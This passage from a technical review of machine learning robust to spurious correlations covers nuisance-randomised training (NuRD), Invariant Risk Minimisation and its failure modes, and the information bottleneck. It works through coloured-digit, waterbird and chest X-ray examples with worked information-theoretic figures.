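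A moderately good proxy for the hospital leaves much of the spurious correlation in place. Suppose the hospital matches the label 90% of the time, and the border identifies the hospital correctly 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to anything else. After weighting based on the border, the hospital still matches the label 74% of the time. If the border identifies the hospital 99% of the time, the figure falls to 54%. Nothing in the first step would reveal the remaining correlation, because the border itself is perfectly balanced.

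Zhang and Ranganath compared a border with the exact background label on the waterbirds, and the two did about equally well. Their task was different, to detect images that belong to none of the training classes, such as a boat on water shown to a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds. A common detector flags an image if the classifier's highest probability is low. A classifier that relies on the background will be confident that the boat is a waterbird, so the detector misses it. With a related detector that uses all the classifier's outputs, and 70% agreement between bird and background in training, reweighting raised the detection score from 82.1 to 86.9, where chance is 50. Penalising I(R;N) alone did worse than the joint penalty.

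Two of the limitations they list apply to NuRD generally. Users have to know the nuisance in advance, and training takes a lot of computation because they retrain the critic after every step of the main model. Prediction takes no more computation than with any other classifier.

The nuisance need not be available when the model is used. If it is, one can fit p⊥(Y|X,N) directly instead of searching for a representation, because the pair (X,N) is uncorrelating and maximally blocking.

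### Corrupting the input to find the nuisance

Often nobody has recorded the nuisance. *Nuisances via Negativa*, a follow-up by Puli and a partly different team, proves that some extra knowledge is then necessary. For any learning algorithm that sees only inputs and labels, there is a family where p⊥(Y|X) is 90% accurate on every member but the algorithm is at most 50% accurate on some member. The proof constructs two families that share a training distribution but need opposite predictors, much as when digit and colour swap roles.

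This approach requires extra knowledge of which features carry the meaning, so that one can corrupt them. For example, cutting a bird picture into small patches and shuffling them destroys most of the bird's shape but preserves the colours and textures of the background. Any success in predicting the label from the shuffled picture T(X) then comes from the nuisance, so NuRD can use p(Y)/p_tr(Y|T(X)) as its weights.

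The new weights equal the old ones if T(X) contains no further information about the meaningful features given the nuisance, and the nuisance adds nothing about the label given T(X). For approximate cases, Proposition 1 shows that the total absolute difference between p⊥ and the resulting distribution of inputs and labels is at most mε, where ε is the root-mean-square difference between p_tr(Y|T(X)) and p_tr(Y|N), and m limits how extreme the new weights can be. An analyst can't estimate ε without nuisance records.

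The coloured digits illustrate the extreme cases. If the corruption removes the digit and keeps the colour, the weights are exactly right. If it removes both, the weights are constant and training is ordinary. If it removes neither, the weights make the label independent of both the digit and the colour, so the model cannot learn to predict the label from either.

The team repeated the waterbird task and replaced the pneumonia task with predicting an enlarged heart, because NuRD had not performed well on pneumonia even with a known nuisance. The correlations were again 90% in training and reversed at test. The team dropped the critic and trained only on the weighted data, because the information penalty is zero when the image determines the nuisance.

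| Source of the weights | Waterbirds, test accuracy | Enlarged heart, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded background or hospital | 87.2% | 81.7% |
| Shuffled patches | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Centre of the image masked | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Low frequencies removed | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Bright pixels removed | 86.9% | 71.0% |
| Random noise added | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| Random crops | 73.7% | 59.9% |
| None (ERM) | 68.0% | 65.3% |

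On the birds, three of the four designed corruptions are practically as good as the recorded background. On the hearts, all four beat ERM but fall short of the recorded hospital by 3 to 11 points. Random crops did worse there than no weighting. This fits the third extreme above, because a crop can easily leave the heart intact, and the weights then penalize the evidence the model should use.

### Partly missing records and knowledge of the task

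Sometimes the nuisance is recorded for only some examples. The penalty can be computed on those examples alone, but they may not be representative. Goldstein and colleagues, in *Learning Invariant Representations with Missing Data* (2021), simulate a case where the chance that the nuisance is missing depends on the input. The two features are again Y − N and Y + N plus noise, and their average is the best representation. The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy, the same measure of dependence that Makar and colleagues use.

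Without a penalty, the discrepancy in the training data was 0.21. A penalty computed from the complete records lowered it to 0.05, and one with access to every nuisance value lowered it to zero. *Doubly robust* estimators also lowered it to zero and matched the full-data method in test accuracy. These estimators combine a model of which records are missing with a model that fills in what those records would have contributed, and they are consistent if either model is correct.

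*Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) addresses the related problem of missing labels by combining observed labels with imputed ones from a possibly biased model. In its data example, simply filling the gaps with predictions from a model trained on 2011 data gave a larger error on all 31 days tested. The method assumes that labels go missing completely at random, but the nuisance records in the 2021 simulation do not.

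Giving a model more information can also make its predictions worse after a shift. *Meta Learning Not to Learn* (McConnell, 2025) extends NuRD to *meta-learning*, where a model trains on many related tasks and then learns a new one from a few examples. In the main simulation, both features contain an offset that varies by task. A model given the offset can subtract it and use the features more precisely. But one feature is an almost noiseless mix of the label and the nuisance, so the model also gets better at exploiting the nuisance. Without NuRD, providing the offset improved predictions in the training environment but made them much worse after the shift.

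NuRD's usual penalty should in theory prevent this. If the label and representation are jointly independent of the nuisance, knowing the offset gives the model nothing to exploit. In practice some nuisance remains in the representation, and the common-effect problem returns, because a feature that mixes offset and nuisance makes the two dependent once its value is known. With the ordinary critic, knowing the offset still helped in training but hurt after the shift. McConnell therefore also gives the critic the model's information about the task, which penalises the additional dependence. Knowing the offset then helped in both settings. When McConnell replaced the learned representation with the exact sum of the features, the ordinary critic's problem disappeared, which supports the explanation that the remaining nuisance caused it. All these results come from synthetic Gaussian data for which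 an ideal representation is known to exist.

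## Invariance across environments as a condition on information

To use NuRD, someone must name the nuisance and either record it or know how to isolate it. Many datasets instead record the environment each example came from, such as the hospital, country or year. *Invariant Risk Minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses this information to keep the features whose relationship with the label is the same in every training environment. The hope is that the relationship will also hold in new environments.

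### What IRM asks for

IRM learns a representation R = r(X) and a single predictor w that takes R as input. It minimises the total loss over the training environments, subject to the constraint that no other predictor from R has a lower loss than w in any individual environment. The problem is *bi-level* because checking the constraint requires solving a separate minimisation for each environment within the main minimisation.

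In the two-environment version of the coloured digits, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while the digit agrees 75% of the time in both. The best predictor from colour assigns the matching label a probability of 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. No single predictor from colour is best in both, so the constraint excludes colour, and it excludes the pair of features for the same reason. The digit and a constant representation both satisfy the constraint, and IRM selects the digit because it has the lower loss.

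Under log loss, the best predictor from R in environment e is p(Y|R,E=e). If w can be any function, one predictor is best everywhere exactly when these conditionals agree, which means that

I(Y;E|R) = 0.

This is the *sufficiency criterion*. Federici and colleagues cite Ferenc Huszár's 2019 post, *Invariant risk minimization: An information theoretic view*, on how the criterion relates to IRM. A value of R that occurs in only one environment automatically satisfies both the IRM constraint and the sufficiency criterion, because there is no other environment to compare it with.

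Squared loss gives a weaker condition, because the best prediction is then the mean and IRM only requires E[Y|R,E=e] to be the same in every environment. This makes no difference for a binary label, whose mean determines its whole distribution, but it can make a large difference for a numerical label. Suppose R is constant, and Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability in one environment and +2 or −2 with equal probability in the other. The mean is zero in both, so the IRM constraint holds. But |Y| determines the environment, so I(Y;E|R) is 1 bit when the environments are equally common.

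Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately allow the noise in Y to differ between environments, because they argue that noise levels vary in real problems and don't affect the best prediction rule. In one of their examples, X₁ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, Y is X₁ plus noise of that same variance, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, but if the regression also includes X₂, the coefficient of X₂ is 0.909 in the first and 0.952 in the second. IRM therefore keeps only X₁, even though the variance of Y around X₁ doubles and I(Y;E|X₁) is positive. Their argument holds for point predictions, but a model scored by log loss must also predict a variance, and no single variance is right in both environments.

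Many representations can satisfy the constraint, so we also need a rule for choosing among them. The *maximal invariant predictor*, from Koyama and Yamaguchi's *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020), is the representation with the largest I(Y;R) among those with I(Y;E|R) = 0. For the coloured digits, this representation is the digit. The rule resembles the one behind NuRD, but it requires sufficiency instead of the uncorrelating condition.

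### Estimating the condition with two predictors

The sufficiency criterion has a direct estimate, because

I(Y;E|R) = H(Y|R) − H(Y|R,E).

H(Y|R) is the lowest log loss of a predictor given only R, and H(Y|R,E) is the lowest log loss of one also given the environment label. An analyst can therefore estimate the difference by training both predictors and subtracting their losses on held-out data. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang et al., 2020) uses this comparison in a method that selects which words of a text a classifier may use for prediction.

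Suppose R is the colour and the two environments are equally common. The environment-blind predictor assigns probability 0.85 to the matching label and has an average loss of 0.610 bits. The environment-aware predictor assigns 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the environment, and has an average loss of 0.595 bits. The gap is 0.014 bits. It is 0.012 bits when R contains both colour and digit, and zero when R is the digit alone.

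Real predictors are imperfect, so the measured gap is I(Y;E|R) plus the blind predictor's excess loss minus the aware predictor's excess loss. A poorly trained aware predictor can therefore hide dependence between Y and E given R, just as a weak critic can in NuRD.

I(Y;E|R) also differs little between the two representations. On the pooled training data, the best predictor from both features has a loss of 0.511 bits, and the best predictor from the digit alone has a loss of 0.811 bits. If we add λ · I(Y;E|R) to the loss, the digit has the lower total only when λ exceeds about 24. A λ that large also multiplies any error in estimating I(Y;E|R) by the same factor.

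### The gradient penalty and what it misses

Since the bi-level problem is hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty and call the result IRMv1. The representation now outputs the prediction itself, for instance as log-odds, and the predictor w is just a number that multiplies this output. They fix w at 1 and minimise

Σₑ [ Lₑ(r) + λ · (∂Lₑ(w·r)/∂w at w = 1)² ],

where Lₑ is the loss in environment e. The derivative is zero if no small change of scale would reduce the loss in that environment. Take the colour predictor that always says 0.85, which has log-odds of 1.735. It is overconfident where colour agrees 80% of the time and underconfident where it agrees 90% of the time, and the derivatives are +0.087 and −0.087 nats. For the digit predictor, both are zero.

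The gradient penalty is smooth at the invariant solution, unlike a penalty on the distance between the best predictors in different environments. That distance is discontinuous there because, when the representation gives a spurious feature a tiny weight, the best linear predictor compensates with a huge coefficient.

However, it only tests changes of scale. Arjovsky and colleagues warned that such a test could give a non-invariant predictor a penalty of zero, and left open whether the loss term would always eliminate such predictors. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that it does not always do so. In their example, the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% at test. The labels are +1 and −1,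 and the loss is half the squared error.

| Predictor | Loss, colour 80% | Loss, colour 75% | Loss at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with any predictor w allowed | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with w a number (the limit of IRMv1 for large λ) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scale-tested predictor relies on colour even more than ERM does. When digit and colour agree, it outputs 0.956 in their direction, while the true means are 0.946 and 0.929 in the two environments. When they disagree, it outputs 0.294 in the digit's direction, while the true means are 0.385 and 0.5. It is therefore too confident when they agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Scaling the output up would reduce the second error and increase the first, and the two effects cancel exactly in both environments, so the penalty is zero. But I(Y;E|R) is positive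 (0.0012 bits if the environments are equally common), so the exact criterion would exclude this representation.

Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help, because with the digit's reliability fixed, the derivative is linear in how often colour agrees with the label. A predictor with zero penalty at two agreement rates therefore has zero penalty at all of them. Kamath and colleagues find that the method picks the bad predictor whenever colour's average agreement with the label across the training environments is above about 72%. They report a similar failure under log loss.

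They also trained small networks on coloured images with many random settings. On the original task, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, but choosing the settings by the training objective gave a model that did worse than always predicting zero. On the task in the table, the two methods had about the same test loss, whereas the exact solution would have done worse than ERM.

### Which criterion bounds concept shift

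Sufficiency is one of three requirements that researchers place on a representation when they have environment labels. The *independence criterion* is I(E;R) = 0, and the *separation criterion* is I(E;R|Y) = 0. The chain rule connects all three:

I(E;R|Y) + I(E;Y) = I(Y;E|R) + I(E;R).

If the label frequencies are the same in every environment, I(E;Y) is zero, and separation is equivalent to sufficiency and independence together. If the frequencies differ, no representation can satisfy both sufficiency and independence, because the right side is at least I(E;Y), which is then positive.

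The concept shift I(Y;T|R) is what matters at test, but nobody can compute it without test labels. Federici and colleagues bound it with quantities that involve the environment E, and the right bound depends on how the training examples were selected.

Proposition 4 assumes that selection depends only on the environment and independent noise, as when a hospital trains on its own scans. Then T gives no information about the label once E is known, so

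I(Y;T|R) ≤ I(Y;E,T|R) = I(Y;E|R) + I(Y;T|R,E) = I(Y;E|R).

A representation that meets the sufficiency criterion therefore has no concept shift.

Proposition 5 lets selection depend on the label too, as when a hospital mostly keeps scans of sick patients. In that case,

I(Y;T|R) ≤ I(Y;T) + I(E;R|Y).

The term I(Y;T) measures *prior shift*, the change in label frequencies between training and test. Separation guarantees zero concept shift if there is no prior shift. One can correct the predictions for prior shift if the test label frequencies are known.

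Requiring independence has no comparable guarantee. In the regression example above, the variance of X₁ differs between environments, so this requirement would exclude X₁, the only feature with a stable coefficient.

Both bounds apply to the whole pool of training and test data. With two training environments and one test environment, all equally common, the I(Y;E|R) of colour is 0.418 bits over the pool, slightly above its concept shift of 0.408 bits. Over the training environments alone, it is 0.014 bits. Any method that uses only training data has to assume that a criterion satisfied in the training environments also holds in unseen ones.

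That assumption fails if the training environments are too alike. Federici and colleagues describe cows that stand on grass and camels that stand on sand in every training location. The background is perfectly stable across locations, so none of the three criteria can remove it, however strong the penalty. This may explain a negative result in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020). In that experiment each label had two colours, and the environments differed in which colour a label had, or in the mix of the two. IRM did no better than ERM, although a model trained on greyscale images worked perfectly. If the labels shared no colours, colour determined the label in every environment, so sufficiency did not require the model to drop it.

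### Tests on three coloured-digit datasets

To separate the criteria, Federici and colleagues made two variants of the coloured digits. All three keep the agreement rates of the two-environment version, and colour agrees with the label 10% of the time at test. The differences are as follows:

- In the original dataset, digits and labels are equally frequent in every environment.
- When *digits vary*, the digits 0 to 4 make up 60% of one training environment and 20% of the other. The label then follows from the digit by the same rule everywhere.
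- When *labels vary*, one label makes up 60% of one training environment and 20% of the other. The digit then follows from the label by the same rule everywhere.

The table gives the three criteria in bits, measured on the training environments. Zero means that the representation satisfies the criterion.

| Dataset | Representation | Independence I(E;R) | Sufficiency I(Y;E\|R) | Separation I(E;R\|Y) |
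|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Digit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original | Colour | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Original | Both | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Digits vary | Digit | 0.091 | 0 | 0.069 |
| Digits vary | Colour | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Digits vary | Both | 0.093 | 0.008 | 0.079 |
| Labels vary | Digit | 0.022 | 0.069 | 0 |
| Labels vary | Colour | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.010 |
| Labels vary | Both | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.010 |

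(The published value for the independence of colour when digits vary is ten times smaller than the one here. It contradicts the identity that links the criteria, so it is probably a misprint.)

The digit has no concept shift in any of the three datasets, so a good criterion should select it every time, but none does. Sufficiency selects the digit in the original data and when digits vary, but when labels vary it ranks the digit behind both colour alone and the two features together. Separation selects the digit in the original data and when labels vary, but when digits vary it penalises the digit six times as heavily as colour. Independence does not distinguish digit from colour in the original data and favours colour when digits vary.

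The causal graph determines which condition holds. When digits vary, the environment affects the digit, which affects the label, so the label is independent of the environment given the digit (sufficiency). When labels vary, the environment affects the label, which affects the digit, so the digit is independent of the environment given the label (separation). No representation satisfies sufficiency in this second case, because the environment changes the label directly and the picture doesn't contain enough information to account for that change.

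The experimental results agreed with the table. The digit value and the colour carry all the relevant information in a picture, so Federici and colleagues could optimise each criterion exactly. With a strong penalty, sufficiency and separation both reduced the test error on the original data. Only sufficiency reduced it when digits varied, and only separation reduced it when labels varied, unless one counts representations that discard the whole picture.

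They then trained neural networks with popular methods built on the same criteria. On the original data, most came close to the exact solutions. IRM ended far from the best solution on both variants, including the one where exact sufficiency succeeds. The separation method was adversarial: it trained a second network, the discriminator, to predict the environment from the representation and the label, and trained the main network to prevent this. It performed poorly when labels varied, although separation is the right criterion there.

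IRM and the adversarial method failed for different reasons. Exact sufficiency implies a zero IRM penalty, but a zero penalty doesn't imply sufficiency, so IRM can stop too early. Its gradients also became very small as λ grew, and larger batches made them less noisy but no larger. The adversarial method was unstable unless the discriminator was close to optimal, and even 64 discriminator updates for each update of the main network did not fully solve this. These were small networks in 2021, but the gap between IRM and sufficiency is mathematical and doesn't depend on network size.

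### Nuisance values as environments

The uncorrelating condition of Puli and colleagues, I(Y;N|R) = 0, resembles sufficiency with the nuisance in place of the environment, but it applies under the nuisance-randomised distribution p⊥. Treating each nuisance value as an environment in the training data skips the randomisation and so imposes a different condition.

For the single training environment, where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, this means putting red digits in one environment and green digits in the other. The digit fails the criterion, because colour adds 0.412 bits about the label once the digit is known. A constant representation also fails, because colour alone gives 0.531 bits. A deterministic representation passes only if it reveals the colour, because the best prediction is different for every combination of digit and colour. The criterion therefore rejects the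 digit, which is the only useful representation, and accepts representations that fail at test.

The whole input would satisfy IRM's invariance condition here, because each combination of digit and colour occurs in only one environment and there is nothing to compare across environments. IRM therefore returns the ERM predictor, which has a test loss of 2.446 bits. If the model did not receive the colour as input, no representation would satisfy the condition.

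Randomising first fixes this. Under p⊥, the digit and the constant representation both pass, as shown earlier. Colour also passes, but its p⊥ predictor does no better than chance.

Weighting by p(Y)/p(Y|E) does the same for environments when labels vary. The label frequencies become equal, and since the digit depends only on the label, the digit then meets the sufficiency criterion. But when digits vary, the same weights make the digit fail the criterion. Before weighting, a digit from 0 to 4 has its usual label with 75% probability in both training environments. After weighting, the probability is 71% in one and 85% in the other. As with the balancing of causes described earlier, whether the weights help depends on the direction of causation.

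### How many environments are enough

Even exact invariance over the training environments may not extend to new ones. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski made this objection for linear models in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), by counting environments. For example, suppose Y is +1 or −1 and two spurious features have the same noise in every environment. In one environment their means are Y and 0, and in the other they are 0 and Y. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has mean Y and the same noise in both environments, so it satisfies sufficiency. IRM keeps the sum because it improves prediction. In a test environment where both means are −Y, the sum tends to have the opposite sign to Y.

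A third training environment where both means are Y would reveal the problem, because the sum would have mean 2Y there. In general, with k spurious features, at least one such combination remains if there are k or fewer environments with linearly independent means, and none remains if there are k + 1 environments in general position.

The original guarantee for IRM has a similar drawback. Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues covers linear models with d observed features and a representation of rank r, which keeps r independent directions. It requires about d − r + d/r training environments that differ in sufficiently varied ways. For ten features, this is 13 environments if r = 2 and 7 if r = 5. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments, and they could not prove a non-linear version.

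Non-linear representations raise a further problem. Kamath and colleagues summarise an example by Rosenfeld's team in which a solution nearly minimises the IRMv1 objective and nearly matches IRM on the training environments, but does no better than ERM on distant ones. The example requires training environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise them. A flexible function can behave like the stable feature near the training data and like any other feature elsewhere, because no constraint applies there.

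Kamath and colleagues prove a more favourable result for finite problems. If inputs and labels take finitely many values, and the probabilities are *analytic* functions of some underlying parameters, almost any two environments suffice for the exact version of IRM. A power series describes an analytic function around each point, so the function's behaviour in one region determines it everywhere. Continuity alone isn't enough, because the distributions may begin to change in a new way just outside the training range. For infinitely many possible inputs, their proof requires a whole region of training environments, which no dataset has.

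### When several representations are invariant

IRM can choose badly even when the training environments reveal every invariance, because a stable relationship with the label does not guarantee a stable loss. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features that take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the mean of the label given either feature alone is 0.3 times that feature's value. Each feature therefore satisfies sufficiency, but the two together do not.

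A value of 0 gives no information about the label. The first feature is 0 a third of the time in every environment, so its loss is always 0.47. The second feature is 0 with a frequency that varies between environments, so its loss ranges from 0.455 to 0.5, the loss of a constant zero prediction. If the second feature is 0 only rarely in every training environment, IRM selects it, and it can become almost useless at test time. The maximal invariant predictor computed on the training environments is then not the safest choice. This resembles the partial ordering of uncorrelating representations, where the better of two depends on the test distribution.

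Requiring the joint distribution of label and representation to be the same in every environment would select the feature with constant loss. But no representation can meet this requirement when label frequencies differ between environments, and sometimes only constant predictors meet it.

Finite samples cause another difficulty. With three environments in which the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour agrees with it 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, IRM with a scalar w learns to use the digit. Kamath and colleagues then changed each of these percentages by half a point or less, as sampling error might, and the exact method returned zero for every input. No useful predictor meets the constraint exactly on such data. A finite λ allows small violations, but it has to grow at the right rate as the sample grows, and no established rule exists for choosing it.

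IRM can also be hard to optimise. In experiments by Koyama and Yamaguchi, the original IRM code worked on coloured digits only if λ jumped to a high value within a certain window of training. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, removed this sensitivity.

### Replies since 2022

One reply, *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), changes the condition to require that the average of the representation for each label be the same in every environment. This is a version of separation that constrains only means. On one coloured-digit task, the test loss was 0.73 nats for ERM, 0.47 for the better of two ways of optimising IRMv1, 0.29 for the new method and 0.24 for a model given the right features. On another, the new method reached 0.64 and IRMv1 stayed at 0.69, which is the loss from guessing. The tests on three datasets above suggest that this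 remedy is limited, because a separation condition can exclude the right feature when the environment affects the label through that feature.

*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025, revised in 2026) uses a different kind of information, *invariant pairs*, such as the same bird photographed against two backgrounds. It finds the directions in a pretrained network's fixed features along which the members of each pair differ most, removes those directions, and trains a predictor on the rest. Its theory assumes that the label's distribution given the remaining, stable features is the same in every environment, which is sufficiency for a linear part of the features.

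With pairs, the analyst no longer has to infer the unstable directions from a few environments. But the differences between pair members must still cover every unstable direction, and pairs that vary only the background don't help identify other nuisances, however many pairs there are. When the pairs do cover every unstable direction, the error from noisy pairs shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number. The method improved average test accuracy on both coloured digits and waterbirds for all eight training objectives that Bai and colleagues tried, including ERM. On a dataset of cars with two spurious cues, combining pairs that varied the background with pairs that varied a second object worked better than using either kind alone.

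Work from 2026 addresses the choice of penalty strength. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study a simple model in which a feature's influence is the product of two weights. They show that invariance penalties fall into two main groups. If a penalty is quadratic in the weights near zero, it removes a spurious feature completely at the finite strength

λ = (a²/μ − μ)/γ,

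where a is how strongly the feature predicts the label, μ is the *weight decay* (an ordinary penalty on large weights), and γ is the feature's sensitivity to the environment. If the penalty is of fourth order, it only shrinks the feature. For example, with a = 0.5, μ = 0.1, γ = 1 and a loss curvature of 1, the feature's influence without a penalty is 0.4. A quadratic penalty removes it at λ = 2.4, while a fourth-order penalty of the same strength leaves 0.12.

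Matching the environments' average features is a quadratic penalty, and so is a gradient-matching method by Koyama and Yamaguchi. Matching only the features' covariances is a fourth-order penalty. A stable feature with low γ survives to a much higher λ than the spurious feature, so there is a range of λ that removes the spurious feature and keeps the stable one. Experiments with small networks, including one on handwritten digits, agreed with these predictions. But the formula requires γ, and Wang and colleagues note that data from finitely many environments don't determine the true sensitivities without further structural or causal assumptions.

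Other papers combine invariance with compression. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* begins with classification tasks where invariance methods fail even though the stable features contain all the information about the label. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* restates the invariance condition in terms of mutual information.

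## Compression and the information bottleneck

Unlike the conditions described so far, compression does not seem to require recorded environments or nuisances. A representation that keeps only what it needs to predict the label discards a nuisance, such as the background, when that nuisance is unrelated to the label. If the two are correlated in training, however, compression often removes the nuisance last.

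### A price on every bit

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the *information bottleneck* in 2000. It chooses the representation that minimises

H(Y|R) + β · I(X;R).

The first term is the lowest log loss that a predictor can reach from R, and the second is the information that R keeps about the input. Keeping one more bit about the input improves the objective only if it lowers the loss by more than β. When β is close to zero, the solution is the smallest representation that keeps all the input's information about the label. If R is a deterministic function of a discrete input, I(X;R) is the entropy H(R).

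For neural networks both terms are hard to compute, so the *variational* information bottleneck replaces them with upper bounds. The encoder outputs a distribution p(r|x) instead of a single value, and a predictor q works from a sample of it. The loss is

E[−log₂ q(Y|R)] + β · E[KL(p(R|X) ‖ s(R))],

where s is a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard normal. The second expectation equals I(X;R) + KL(p(R) ‖ s(R)), so it overstates the information by however much the actual distribution of R differs from the reference. Suppose an encoder maps red to a normal distribution around 1 and green to one around −1, each with variance 0.1. The penalty is 1.73 bits, although R can't contain more than 1 bit about two equally common colours.

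A conditional version penalises I(X;R|Y), the information about the input that remains once the label is known. Since R depends on the label only through X, the chain rule gives

I(X;R) = I(Y;R) + I(X;R|Y).

The conditional version therefore changes only the weight of the penalty. For β below 1, penalizing I(X;R) with weight β gives the same solutions as penalizing I(X;R|Y) with weight β/(1 − β).

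The training distribution of the digit-and-colour example gives these values, in bits:

| Representation kept | I(X;R) | I(Y;R) | I(X;R\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour | 1.881 | 0.601 | 1.280 |
| Colour | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| Digit | 1 | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among these four representations, the bottleneck selects both features when β is below 0.079, the colour alone between 0.079 and 0.531, and neither above 0.531. It never selects the digit alone, because the digit incurs the same compression penalty as the colour but is less informative about the label. The digit does even worse under the conditional measure, which counts its frequent disagreements with the label as useless detail.

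With real images, the bottleneck favours colour even more, because the shape of a handwritten digit takes many more bits to describe than its colour. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) makes this point about systems that compress an input before sending it to a receiver for classification. Such a system may send the colour and drop the digit if it is trained with the plain bottleneck. To counter this, the paper adds a penalty on I(Y;E|R), the sufficiency criterion.

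### Why compression can remove a nuisance

There is nevertheless a theorem that compression produces invariance. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance as a variable that affects the input and is independent of the label, so that I(Y;N) = 0. They consider *sufficient* representations in the sense that I(Y;R) = I(Y;X), meaning that R keeps everything the input says about the label. (This is a different requirement from the sufficiency criterion, which concerns environments.) Their Proposition 3.1 states that

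I(R;N) ≤ I(X;R) − I(X;Y).

To see why, note that R depends on the label and the nuisance only through X. By the data-processing inequality and the chain rule,

I(R;N) + I(Y;R|N) = I(Y,N;R) ≤ I(X;R).

If Y and N are independent, I(Y;R|N) equals I(Y;R,N), which is at least I(Y;R). For a sufficient representation R, I(Y;R) equals I(X;Y), so I(Y;R|N) is at least I(X;Y). Subtracting I(X;Y) from I(X;R) therefore gives an upper bound on I(R;N), because only the information R carries beyond the I(X;Y) bits needed for the label can describe the nuisance.

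The bound is nearly tight for some nuisance. Achille and Soatto show that the input can always be written as a function of the label and a variable independent of the label, and that for this variable the slack is at most H(Y|X). They conclude that if the slack is negligible, as when the input determines the label, a sufficient representation is as insensitive to nuisances as possible exactly when it is minimal. The result also suggests why ordinary networks become insensitive to changes such as small translations. A narrow or noisy layer limits how much information passes through, so if the later layers still predict the label as well as before, the lost information was not needed for that prediction.

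The independence premise is exactly what a spurious correlation violates. Without it, I(Y;R|N) can be smaller by as much as I(Y;N), and the bound becomes

I(R;N) ≤ I(X;R) − I(X;Y) + I(Y;N).

Suppose the input contains only the colour, which agrees with the label 90% of the time. The original bound would limit a representation that keeps the colour to 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits of information about the nuisance. The representation actually has the full bit, and the extra term accounts for the difference. If the input also contains the digit, each of the four combinations of digit and colour gives the label a different probability in training. The input then can't be compressed without losing information about the label, so the smallest sufficient representation is the whole input, including the colour.

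Achille and Soatto mention spurious correlations between nuisances and labels, but under their definition these can arise only by chance in a finite training set. The theorem does not cover nuisances as Puli's team defines them, which are correlated with the label in the training distribution itself.

The premise holds again under the nuisance-randomised distribution p⊥. There the full input has 2 bits of entropy and the digit has 1, while both carry 0.189 bits about the label. Compressing the full input to the digit therefore reduces the information about the colour from 1 bit to 0 without losing any about the label. The digit was never optimal under the bottleneck objective in training, but under p⊥ it is the best of the four representations for every β between 0 and 0.189. Compression here therefore requires the same outside knowledge of the nuisance that it seemed to make unnecessary.

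### Where an entropy penalty helps invariance

If the data come with environment labels, compression has the smaller role of choosing among representations that already pass an invariance test. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, by Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, shows that compression can be necessary for this choice. The paper calls invariant features *fully informative* if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label, and *partially informative* if it does. The digit in the usual example is partially informative, because the colour adds 0.412 bits about the label in training. Ahuja's team argue that most human-labelled data are of the fully informative kind, because people label a cow by looking at the animal itself.

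Invariance methods struggle when an invariant feature fully determines the label, though this case may look easier. For example, suppose an invariant feature is 0 or 1 and always equals the label, while a spurious feature usually equals it, with a frequency that varies between environments. A classifier that adds half the spurious feature to the invariant one and predicts 1 when the total exceeds 0.75 is right on every training example in every environment. It therefore satisfies the IRM constraint, as does every other classifier that gives the invariant feature the larger weight. Adding more environments of this kind, even infinitely many, excludes none of these classifiers. The information criterion doesn't exclude the spurious feature either, because I(Y;E|R) is zero whether R contains both features or only the invariant one.

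Completely reversing the correlation does not affect this classifier's accuracy, as long as both features stay at 0 or 1. But the classifier can fail when the spurious feature leaves its training range. For example, if the spurious feature is 3 and the invariant feature is 0, the total is 1.5 and the prediction is wrong.

Ahuja and colleagues make this precise for linear classification. The label depends on which side of a plane the invariant features lie, and may then be flipped by noise that has the same rate everywhere. The *support* of a feature is the set of values that occur with positive probability, and the results depend on which supports at test lie within those seen in training:

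- If the invariant features can take new values, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in every environment. This assumes that the training values are bounded and leave a gap around the dividing plane. A slightly tilted plane then fits the training data equally well and disagrees with the true one elsewhere.
- If every combination of invariant and spurious features at test could also occur in training, both ERM and IRM succeed, even with classifiers that use the spurious features.
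- If the invariant features stay within their training support but the spurious ones do not, both ERM and IRM fail.

Linear regression is more forgiving, because a correctly estimated slope remains correct outside the training range.

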